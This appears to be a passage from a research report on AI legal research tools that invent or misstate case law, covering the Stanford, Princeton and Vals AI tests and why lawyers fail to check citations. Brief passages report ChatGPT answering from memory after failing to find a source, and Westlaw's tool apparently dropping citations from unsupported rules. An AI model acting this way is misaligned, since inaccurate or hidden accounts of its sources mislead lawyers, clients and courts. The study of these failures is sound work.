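A model can also retrieve the right document and misstate what it contains. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research reported that the Supreme Court in *Robers v. United States* had counted a lender's receipt of collateral as the return of part of a fraudulent loan, when the court had held the opposite. In another answer, the tool reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

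### The Stanford test of Lexis and Westlaw

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested the commercial products Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI in the spring of 2024. Ask Practical Law AI searches guides and articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers instead of case law. For comparison, the researchers also put the questions to GPT-4 with no database.

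The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions. Eighty were general legal research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 concerned differences between courts or recent changes in the law. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian could be guilty of theft for blocking sunlight from solar panels. The researchers preregistered the questions, filing them publicly before the test, so they could not pick out the ones that the tools got wrong.

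The researchers graded every answer by hand on two measures. Correctness is whether the answer is factually right and relevant. Groundedness is whether the sources it cites support its main claims. The table shows how they would grade possible answers to the question of whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Grade | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
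| Yes, with no citation | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| The tool declines to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |

One false statement was enough to make an answer incorrect, however much of the rest was right.

Three people graded the answers first. A fourth, who had only the written instructions and could not see the earlier grades, then regraded a sample of 48 and chose the same final category for 41 of them (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.77. That is good agreement for legal judgments, but differences of a few points between tools mean little.

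| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | nearly half | 175 |

The fifth column, calculated from the other figures, shows that Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's overall hallucination rate only because it so often failed to give a full answer. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4 overall. But when the two Thomson Reuters products answered, their responses were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have raised its error rate.

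Westlaw's longer answers explain part of its higher error rate, because each extra sentence is another chance to be wrong. If errors were equally likely in every word, Lexis+ AI answers as long as Westlaw's would have contained an error about 31% of the time, still well below Westlaw's 44%.

The two products also tended to hallucinate for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. Westlaw's tool often found useful documents and then misdescribed them, a mistake a lawyer can discover only by reading the documents.

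Westlaw's tool stated some rules from overruled cases without citing the cases, so readers had no source to check. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw's citator had marked with a red flag. If so, it was removing citations from the statements that most needed checking.

These percentages do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday legal work, as the researchers themselves say. They chose hard questions to test the vendors' claim that RAG had solved the problem. The sample is also small enough, at 202 questions, that chance alone could move Westlaw's 33% by about six points in either direction.

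### How many of the errors were invented cases

The 17% and 33% figures include every false or unsupported statement, and the study gives no separate rate for invented cases. It lists 20 examples of hallucinations from the three products, and none is a nonexistent case. The closest is a paragraph that Westlaw's tool attributed to the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure, which contain no such paragraph. But the products could apparently invent cases too, since the researchers mention a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025.

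Later writers have blurred this distinction. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) misdescribes the study's finding as "false citations" in 17% to 33% of responses. A reader could easily take this to mean that a third of Westlaw's answers cited fake cases, which the study did not find.

There is good reason to use broad definitions, because a real case cited for the wrong rule can mislead a court as badly as an invented one. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls invented cases "the simplest failure, not the whole problem." But checking that a case exists catches an invented one, while most of the errors in the Stanford examples would pass that check, as the errors in the *Farris* briefs did.

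### The dispute with the vendors

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's main AI research tool. Critics called that unfair, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). One question in the study was "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in Obergefell?" She had not dissented, but Ask Practical Law AI answered as if she had. When Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker put the same question to the Westlaw tool, it corrected the false premise.

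Thomson Reuters said that the researchers had used Practical Law for a purpose it was not meant for. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and one of the researchers, replied that the company had not granted three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. Practice guides are a poor substitute for a case law database, but Thomson Reuters had little reason to object to the choice when it had not given the researchers access to its main product. The researchers also point out that Thomson Reuters marketed Practical Law for general legal research.

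The company then gave them access, and they ran the questions on the Westlaw tool from May 23 to 27. It gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, replied that the company's own tests on hundreds of real research questions had found about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford team found more errors because it included types of question that Westlaw users rarely or never ask.

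That could explain some of the gap, since routine questions are probably easier. Trick questions are a less likely explanation, although an article reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates On Westlaw AI* took Dahn to be referring to them. Only 22 of the study's 202 questions had false premises, and accuracy was highest on those and lower on the kinds of question that lawyers research. The company's 90% is also hard to assess because the vendors have not published their internal data, as a commentary quoted in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out.

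LexisNexis also objected. Jeff Pfeifer, its chief product officer, told Law360, which LexisNexis owns, that the researchers had never contacted the company and that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*). He told LawSites that the company had released an improved version of its tool in late April, after the Stanford team ran its tests. Meanwhile, on a page titled *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company promoted a favorable finding from the study's first version, that Lexis+ AI was accurate more than three times as often as the Thomson Reuters product.

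Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Magesh and colleagues quote Dahn's statement that RAG "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" as an overstated claim. LawSites published the rest of the passage, in which Dahn said that made-up case names and statutes had become uncommon. That narrower claim may well have been true, and the Stanford study does not test it. Dahn later argued in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) that all of these mistakes should be called errors or inaccuracies, because people often use "hallucination" to mean only a fabrication.

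LexisNexis's promise was similarly narrow. A linked citation opens a document in its database, and Pfeifer said that a missing link means the company could not validate the citation. The link therefore saves the lawyer much of the work of checking that a source exists, but the lawyer still has to check whether the source supports the claim it is cited for. A lawyer who reads "hallucination-free" in an advertisement could reasonably expect the tool to have done both checks.

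### How often ChatGPT invents a case

*Who Checks the Citations?*, by Liu and colleagues at Princeton, measured fabricated citations more directly. The researchers collected filings that contained AI-invented citations and wrote 92 prompts that could have produced them. One prompt gives some facts about a plaintiff who cannot afford court fees and asks for an objection, with relevant cases, to a magistrate judge's recommendation against waiving the fees.

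The researchers gave all 92 prompts to eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 (released in late 2025), each of which had been the default for free users at some point. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, about 11 per document. The team looked them up in CourtListener and Westlaw and counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or its name did not match its number. Westlaw filled the gaps in CourtListener. This matters because *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* argues that reported hallucination rates depend on how complete the checking database is.

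The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Liu and colleagues estimated the probability of a difference that large arising by chance at about 0.001. They compared GPT-5.1 with the model that had the lowest of the eight rates, which makes the rise look somewhat steeper than it might against a typical GPT-4o model. Still, the results don't support the idea that each new model invents fewer cases.

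One possible reason for the rise is that newer models cite less famous cases, about which they have seen less text. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had itself been cited more than 500 times, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o model. But GPT-4o models also had the lowest hallucination rates, so citing obscure cases does not necessarily lead to inventing them.

These rates could be too high for ordinary legal drafting, because every prompt came from a filing in which something had already gone wrong. The test also did not count false quotations or real cases cited for the wrong point, so the rates are too low as a measure of all citation errors.

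The largest uncertainty is whether the models could search the web, which the researchers don't specify in their description of the experiment. If search was off, 6.57% is the rate for models working from memory, and someone using ChatGPT with search would probably get fewer fake citations. If it was on, about one citation in 15 was bad even with search.

### The risk in a brief with 30 citations

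A rate of 1.23% sounds low, but a brief contains many citations and one fake can be enough for a sanction. If *p* is the chance that any one citation is fake, and errors occur independently, then the chance that a brief with *n* citations contains at least one fake is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 30 citations, the Princeton rates give these results:

| Model | Fakes per citation | Expected fakes in the brief | Chance of at least one |
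|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 25% | 7.5 | more than 99.9% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 0.4 | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 2.0 | 87% |

So even the best of the eight models would put a fake in nearly a third of such briefs, before anyone checked them.

Errors are probably not independent, though. A model may invent several cases in a document on a subject it handles poorly and none in the next. In *Wadsworth*, eight of the nine cases cited were fake. If each citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being fake, only about three in a billion nine-citation motions would have that many fakes. An average rate describes the *Wadsworth* motion badly, perhaps because the firm's in-house platform had a much higher rate than GPT-5.1 or because the request for "more case law" was especially likely to produce fakes.

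When fake citations cluster, fewer briefs contain them, but each affected brief contains more. At GPT-5.1's rate, a 30-citation brief would contain about two fakes on average. If the affected briefs had four each, about half of all briefs would be affected instead of 87%.

Spot checks often miss fake citations. If a brief has 30 citations, two of them fake, a lawyer who looks up five at random will miss both fakes 69% of the time. A lawyer who looks up ten will still miss both 44% of the time. Looking up all 30 should find both, and takes about half an hour at a minute each.

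### Newer models and current products

Newer evidence suggests that whether a model searches before it answers matters most. *NitiBench+* (2026), a November test of 33 models on Thai law, checked every statute section the models cited. The best models almost never invented one, even from memory. With a search tool, all 13 proprietary models and two open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek invented none or almost none. Several smaller models rarely or never used the tool, and some of those invented around a fifth of the sections they cited.

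When citing from memory, a version of the Chinese model GLM 5.3 Flash specially trained in law still invented 11.1% of its citations, compared with 14.9% for the ordinary version.

Models probably cite statutes more accurately than cases. A country has a limited number of laws, and many texts repeat their names and section numbers, while courts issue new decisions every day. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the authorities that several older models had cited in exam answers. The graduate marked 66.9% of the references to precedents as hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the references to laws, counting misquotations of real sources. A near-zero rate on Thai statutes is therefore weak evidence about how often the same models would invent an American case.

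Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three specialized products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT on American law in July 2025. Law firms supplied 200 research questions with model answers, and the testers dropped one because of a wording error. Lawyers from another firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded all the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up half the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity 10%.

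The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT, which searched the web by default, matched the specialized products' average accuracy of 80% but scored six points lower on the quality of its sources. When ChatGPT could not find a particular judgment or law, its response noted this but still gave an answer from its training data, which is how a model without a database invents cases. The lawyers' score may understate their performance, because their shorter answers lost points for omissions and they received fewer zeros than the AI products.

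The Vals AI test is a better test of everyday research than the Stanford test, because practicing lawyers wrote the questions to represent their normal work. But it gives no rate of invented citations, because fake, weak and irrelevant cases would all lower the score for sources and Vals AI does not separate them. The test also left out requests for authority to support a particular argument, which Schwartz sought from ChatGPT in *Mata* and the *Wadsworth* drafter sought from his firm's platform.

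All the market leaders are also missing from the Vals AI results, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. A vendor is more likely to withdraw after a bad score than a good one, so the published results may make legal AI products as a group look better than they are. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

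Lexis and Westlaw have both replaced or extended the tools Stanford tested. LLRX's article notes that the study covers neither Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor the version of Westlaw's CoCounsel released in August 2025, and it advises lawyers to read the results with caution. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) examines AI surveys of statutes across all 50 states, which reveal little about invented cases. Both companies now advertise such surveys as saving hours or even weeks of research.

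None of these tests shows how often Protégé or the newer CoCounsel cites a nonexistent case, or how often a 2026 chatbot does so when it drafts an American brief with search turned on. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that researchers publish evaluations of legal AI slowly while the tools change quickly, and that existing studies measure different tasks. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), which summarized the evidence in October 2026, still gave the spring 2024 figures of 17% to 33% for commercial research tools. It also describes a federal case from that month in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

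## Why a trained professional might skip or fail the check

Looking up a case takes about a minute, and most lawyers know how to do it. There are four possible reasons why some people skip this check, or do it and still miss the problem. Checking may take more effort than it seems to be worth. Fluent AI writing may discourage people from checking. Errors may be rare enough that people stop expecting them. When several people handle a brief, each may rely on the others to check it.

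### What checking costs and what it saves

A lawyer who cared only about money would check a brief whenever

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the brief contains a fake, *d* is the chance that someone notices and a court penalizes the lawyer, *L* is the resulting loss, and *C* is the cost of checking.

For a lawyer whose time is worth $400 an hour, checking a brief's 30 citations at five minutes each takes two and a half hours and costs $1,000. If errors are independent, the chance that the brief contains at least one fake is 31% with the best ChatGPT model in the Princeton test and 87% with GPT-5.1. The median payment, among cases where one was recorded, is $3,000. At 31%, the expected loss is at most $930, so the check would cost more than it saves even if the court were certain to catch and fine the lawyer. At 87%, the check pays for itself only if *d*, the chance of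 being caught and fined, is above 38%.

Those are support checks. Existence checks alone, at a minute each, would cost $200.

A fine is also rarely the whole loss. A court may suspend the lawyer, and clients may leave. Suppose these bring the total to $50,000, which equals 125 hours of lost work at $400. The table shows how likely the penalty must be before checking pays:

| Check | Chance of a fake | If the loss is $3,000 | If the loss is $50,000 |
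|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes per citation | 31% | Never pays | 6.5% |
| Five minutes per citation | 87% | 38% | 2.3% |
| One minute per citation | 31% | 22% | 1.3% |
| One minute per citation | 87% | 8% | 0.5% |

If the lawyer also counts harm to the client, these thresholds fall further. In *Lacey* the client lost the discovery she wanted, and in *Couvrette* the court sanctioned the client too. A client can also lose because the judge finds an argument unsupported without asking why.

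Nobody knows the true value of *d*, but cost explains skipped support checks much better than it explains skipped existence checks. A lawyer who skips a $200 search with $50,000 at stake must think that a penalty is very unlikely or that the brief contains no fake citations.

A client who pays by the hour covers the cost of checking citations, while a lawyer on a flat or contingent fee absorbs it. If this cost is why lawyers fail to check, the failures should be more common among those who absorb it. Plaintiffs' lawyers, who often work on contingency, outnumber defense lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample, though that gap has other possible explanations.

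*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) uses similar reasoning to conclude that attorneys now check AI-generated briefs because failing to check costs more. This holds only if lawyers have a realistic idea of *p*. Even if a fake citation were certain to be caught and would cost $50,000, a lawyer who believes that one brief in 1,000 contains a fake would put the expected loss at $50 and see a $200 check as a waste. Lawyers also have little to base an estimate on. *From Process to Evidence* argues that they would need to know how often a tool fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure, and that no such evidence exists for legal AI.

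### The verification-value paradox

If lawyers did check everything, AI might save them very little. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues that AI's efficiency gains bring a matching need to verify its output by hand, so its net value to lawyers is often negligible. Net value here means the savings in time and money minus the cost of manual checking. In a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls the claim a hypothesis and supports it by arguing that the more people trust AI, the more its mistakes cost clients. According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, the study also concludes that automated checkers don't remove the cost of checking, because they may have the same flaws.

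Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, so checking is part of the job. It argues that even a mediocre draft saves time because editing is faster than starting from a blank page. It also points out that Yuvaraj has no timings of lawyers at work. In the comments, a lawyer with more than 30 years in practice answers that invented cases create a new kind of work, because a researcher using textbooks and citators does not spend time hunting for a case that never existed.

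Whether the paradox holds depends on how deep the check goes. Suppose a 30-citation brief takes 12 hours to write by hand and five hours with an AI draft, a saving of seven hours. Existence checks take half an hour and leave most of that saving. Five-minute support checks leave four and a half hours. Reading all 30 opinions in full takes ten hours, which makes the AI draft slower than writing by hand. (The 12 hours would already include reading the important cases.)

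A lawyer can also use AI for only part of the work. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes using AI to "kickstart" research and find the right vocabulary, and always checking the citations.

*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) notes that checking whether a cited authority exists does not reveal whether the filing misrepresents it. Yuvaraj's argument is strongest when the AI has left out a controlling case, because no citation check can find that omission. *From Process to Evidence* observes that the only way to discover it is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do.

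The paradox can't excuse missing a fabricated citation, because the search that would reveal it takes little of the time AI saves. But it may help explain the temptation to skip the check. A lawyer who turned to AI because a deadline was close has already committed the saved hours to something else, and every check takes time away from that.

### Automation bias and the look of a proper citation

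Lawyers may also underestimate *p* because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount signs that it is wrong. Psychologists first studied it in fields such as aviation, long before chatbots existed. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues, who defined it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing." They distinguished commission errors, in which people follow bad advice from a machine, from omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A lawyer who pastes an invented case into a brief makes a commission error, while one who assumes a citation is sound because the software raised no warning makes an omission error.

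The proposed explanation is that people make less effort when a machine gives them an answer. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' conclusion that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have. It also cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases.

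Language models may strengthen the effect because they write so well. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026) argues in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* that their persuasive, human-like output encourages professionals to rely on them too much. Made-up legal citations are especially convincing. Before chatbots, someone who wrote a case name, volume, page, court and year in the correct form had nearly always copied them from a real source, since inventing them took effort and had little point. Liu and colleagues cite a 2009 order from Puerto Rico that discusses a made-up citation, but such cases were rare. Readers could reasonably treat correct form as a sign that someone had done the research. Language models produce the correct form without the research, and readers may be slow to change their habits.

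Automation bias differs from not knowing that AI can be wrong. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early sanctions cases often said they did not know AI could fabricate information, or thought it was something like Westlaw. Learning that AI fabricates information should correct that misunderstanding. In a survey of 380 Indian law students, for example, those who had already encountered fabricated citations reported checking more often (*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026)).

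If automation bias is at work, by contrast, we would expect even lawyers who know about the risk to fail the check, and to miss well-formatted fakes more often than clumsy ones. The Ellis George partner in *Lacey* had read the state bar's guidance on AI, and the *Wadsworth* drafter had received training. Both cases are consistent with automation bias, but they are weak evidence for it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines a European Union law that requires makers of high-risk AI systems to help human overseers stay aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that it is hard to prove that the bias occurred in a particular case. Sanctions records have the same limitation, because a lawyer who trusted the AI too much and one who didn't care would both file an unchecked brief.

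The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on prescribing software, found that harder tasks and interruptions made no difference to either type of error measured. Being busy may therefore matter less than lawyers claim when they excuse their mistakes.

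### Rare errors are easier to miss

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched images somewhat like airport baggage scans. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the test with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among toys, clothes and other objects. They missed 10% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 31% when only 2% of the images did. But participants who could press a key to correct their previous answer missed only 10% of the rare tools. In many of the misses, people had seen the tool but answered too quickly. A lawyer can return to a citation at any time before filing, so this kind of haste should matter less in a brief.

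Trained professionals also miss rare targets at slower tasks. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that specialists missed 30% of cancers mixed into their normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set where it was common. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could tell them apart from other objects about as well as when targets were common, but they were much more inclined to answer that no target was there. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. This shift may be overstated, since smaller studies tended to report larger ones.

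Slowing people down may not help them find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts to improve detection, including forcing slower answers and having two people search together. Only bursts of common targets, with feedback, increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. Mind wandering may be one reason slower answers didn't help, since Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to it.

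None of these experiments involved legal citations, and searching a database is different from scanning an image. Once a lawyer types a citation into Westlaw, the result is usually clear. The rarity of fakes is more likely to affect whether a lawyer searches at all, or whether a lawyer notices a fake when skimming. The best model in the Princeton test fabricated 1.23% of its citations. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 29% of lawyers would find no fakes in their first 100 citations and might reasonably conclude that the tool was safe.

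Better tools could therefore make lawyers less vigilant, but fewer fakes might still get through. Suppose lawyers miss fakes at the rates in the 2005 experiment. Among 1,000 citations, a tool with a 25% error rate produces 250 fakes, and lawyers who miss 7% of them let through about 17. A tool with a 1.23% error rate produces about 12, and lawyers who miss 30% let through about four. Even if they stopped checking, only about 12 would get through. But at GPT-5.1's 6.57% error rate, lawyers who stopped checking would let through about 66, far more than careful lawyers using the worst tool.

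### When each person relies on the one before

Several people often review a brief, which makes it safer if they check the citations themselves rather than trust earlier reviewers. If four people check independently and each misses 30% of the fakes, a fake gets past all of them 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.8% of the time. If the last three trust the first, it gets through 30% of the time. If each of the last three checks half the time and otherwise trusts the work, it gets through about 8% of the time.

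These figures apply only if the first person checks. In *Lacey*, each lawyer thought someone else had checked the outline, so no one did, and the fake citations stayed in.

Social loafing is a drop in individual effort on shared work. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that closely resembles legal cite-checking. Participants checked a document for errors after someone else had done so. They spent less time and missed more errors when the earlier reviewer was highly reliable, but not when that reviewer was less reliable. Lawyers may therefore be most likely to miss a fabricated citation when it comes from a respected senior colleague.

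Cymek's own experiments used simulated mammograms. Second inspectors who could see the first inspectors' marks spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors, but they did not spend significantly less time than people working alone. The second check still helped, and in the final block of images, pairs found 67% of the targets, while people working alone found 36%.

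People can also loaf when their partner is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students inspect images of circuit boards for defects. Some students worked alone, and others worked after a robot that had marked nearly all the defects but missed five. Those working alone found 4.2 of the five on average, while those working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups examined almost all of every board, so the students paired with the robot apparently paid less attention to what they saw. A lawyer could read every line of an AI draft with the same reduced attention.

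If diffusion of responsibility causes the failures, they should cluster where one person hands work to another, and adding signatures should do little to prevent them. *Lacey* and *Wadsworth* fit that pattern. But half of the firms and offices in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices. Many of those lawyers had no colleague to rely on, though they could still have trusted the software.

### Cheaper drafting means more to check

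AI also increases the amount of text to check. Liu and colleagues compare this to the Jevons paradox, the 19th-century observation that using coal more efficiently led people to burn more of it. If drafting becomes cheaper, lawyers and litigants may file more, and the total work of checking can grow even as error rates fall. Newer models also produce longer lists of citations, which adds to the work.

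Suppose a lawyer files four briefs a month with 15 citations each. At five minutes per citation, checking that the sources support the brief's claims takes five hours a month. If AI lets the lawyer file eight briefs with 25 citations each, the same checks take almost 17 hours. A lawyer who still sets aside five hours can check only 30% of the citations. The rate of fake citations would have to fall by 70% to keep their number the same.

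It is uncertain how far this applies to lawyers, because they have not brought more federal cases since ChatGPT appeared. Any extra volume would have to come from longer or more frequent filings in each case. The argument is stronger for judges and opposing counsel, who face a large increase in filings by pro se litigants. Still, Liu and colleagues list several cases in which attorneys blamed a lack of time for not checking their own citations, including *Kaur v. Desso* in New York and *Dehghani v. Castro* in New Mexico.

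### Or are these just careless lawyers?

A simpler explanation is that AI has exposed a few careless lawyers. According to a column on the website Xira, people often blame "dumb and lazy lawyers," though the columnist doubts that this fully explains the problem. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* argues that in every documented case, a human ethical failure followed the technical failure.

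Some evidence suggests that carelessness is the main reason lawyers miss fabricated citations. Charlotin's database had 587 American entries involving lawyers by October 2026, while New York alone has more than 193,000 resident attorneys, and some lawyers appear in the database repeatedly. But the count leaves out every fake that nobody caught, so we can't conclude from it that careless lawyers are a small minority. If carelessness is the main cause, the same lawyers should make other mistakes, and careful lawyers should be safe whatever tool they use.

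Many of the sanctioned lawyers also had long, clean records. That could mean they were careful, or that their carelessness used to do less damage. According to Slaw's critique, litigators have long reused arguments with inherited citations and relied on headnotes (short summaries printed above an opinion) instead of reading the decisions. A lawyer who did that might misstate a case but would seldom cite one that did not exist. A lawyer who relies on a chatbot's citations without reading the decisions can end up citing a fabricated case.

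The K&L Gates associate in *Lacey* checked some citations in a single brief but not others, depending on who had supplied the case. Carelessness as a personal trait does not explain that difference.

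## Experiments and surveys on how lawyers, students and judges check AI work

Court records cannot settle which of these explanations is right, because nobody assigned the sanctioned lawyers to different tools, deadlines or colleagues, as an experimenter could. *From Process to Evidence* recommends that an experiment measure both how often people accept correct AI output and how often they catch wrong output. Both rates matter because a lawyer who deleted every citation in a draft would catch all the fakes but also lose the valid ones. Researchers have measured these rates for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics. The closest evidence for legal work comes from experiments with law students, in which researchers mainly wanted to know whether AI made the work better or faster.

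### Trials with law students

In the first randomized trial, run in the summer of 2023, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 60 students at the University of Minnesota four tasks, including a complaint and a client memo (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Students did some of the work with GPT-4 and some without, after several hours of training that covered ways to reduce hallucinations. GPT-4 cut the time per task by 12% to 32% but changed grades by less than a quarter of a point on a four-point scale. The main results don't include the errors that students failed to remove.

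Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a larger trial in October 2024. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that 127 students from Minnesota and the University of Michigan took part, most of them probably a year or two from practice. They each completed six assignments of the kind a new associate might get:

- an email to a client
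- a legal memo for a partner
- a written analysis of a complaint
- a nondisclosure agreement
- a motion to consolidate, which asks a court to combine cases
- a persuasive letter about whether a noncompete agreement was enforceable

Each student did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. OpenAI's o1-preview was a general-purpose reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Vincent, from the legal research company vLex, used retrieval-augmented generation to draw on legal sources. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), one group did the first assignment without AI, the second with Vincent and the third with o1-preview, then repeated that order. The other two groups started at different points in the cycle, so the researchers could compare all three conditions on every assignment.

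The students received training on the AI tools beforehand and reported their own working times. Graders scored the work for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism without knowing which tool a student had used. The registry entry lists no time limit and no instruction to verify citations, although either could strongly affect how much people check.

The legal news site LawNext gives most of these results from the working paper of March 2025, and Law360 adds the count of four hallucinations without AI:

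| Measure | No AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gain, in the four assignments that improved | Baseline | about 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Time saved, in five of the six assignments | Baseline | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Hallucinations in all submitted work | 4 | 11 | 3 |

The tools improved the work mostly by making the writing clearer, better organized and more professional, and o1-preview also improved the legal analysis in three assignments. Neither tool consistently made the work more accurate. On one assignment, students using Vincent were less accurate than those working without AI.

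Students who answered a questionnaire afterward also misjudged the tools. They thought o1-preview had helped more with speed and Vincent more with quality, but o1-preview produced the larger quality gains. In the earlier GPT-4 trial, students correctly identified the tasks where the tool helped most. A lawyer who relies on an impression of a tool to decide how much to check its work may therefore misjudge how much checking it needs, even after using the tool.

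### The hallucinations that students left in

The hallucination count comes closest to measuring what people fail to catch, because the students could have removed these errors before handing in their work. The count is very small, however. If all 127 students finished all six assignments, each condition produced 254 pieces of work. The 11 hallucinations with o1-preview come to about one for every 23 pieces, compared with one for every 64 without AI and one for every 85 with Vincent.

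Differences that small could easily be chance. If o1-preview made no difference, and each of the 15 hallucinations in the o1-preview and unaided work was equally likely to appear in either, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would happen about 12% of the time. The evidence for a difference between Vincent, with three hallucinations, and no AI, with four, is even weaker. Those counts are compatible with Vincent users leaving in four times as many hallucinations as unaided students, or only a ninth as many. If one student was responsible for several hallucinations, the evidence is weaker than these figures imply.

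Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* tells lawyers that Vincent, which Clio now sells, did not increase hallucination rates in the trial. That describes the totals fairly but is weak evidence that Vincent is safe. Clio also says the published study had 137 students, though the ten extra students would hardly change the comparison. The published abstract still says that Vincent avoids introducing more hallucinations, but it reports productivity gains of 50% to 130%, compared with 34% to 140% in the working paper. Since the analysis changed between versions, the final hallucination counts may also differ.

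The totals don't separate invented cases from other false statements. The working paper version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* mentions both made-up cases and hallucinated facts as risks of AI. Unless some students used AI against the rules, the four hallucinations in unaided work show that the category also includes errors AI didn't generate. Some assignments also gave students little reason to cite a case. A nondisclosure agreement normally contains no case citations, and the complaint analysis focused on a document the researchers supplied.

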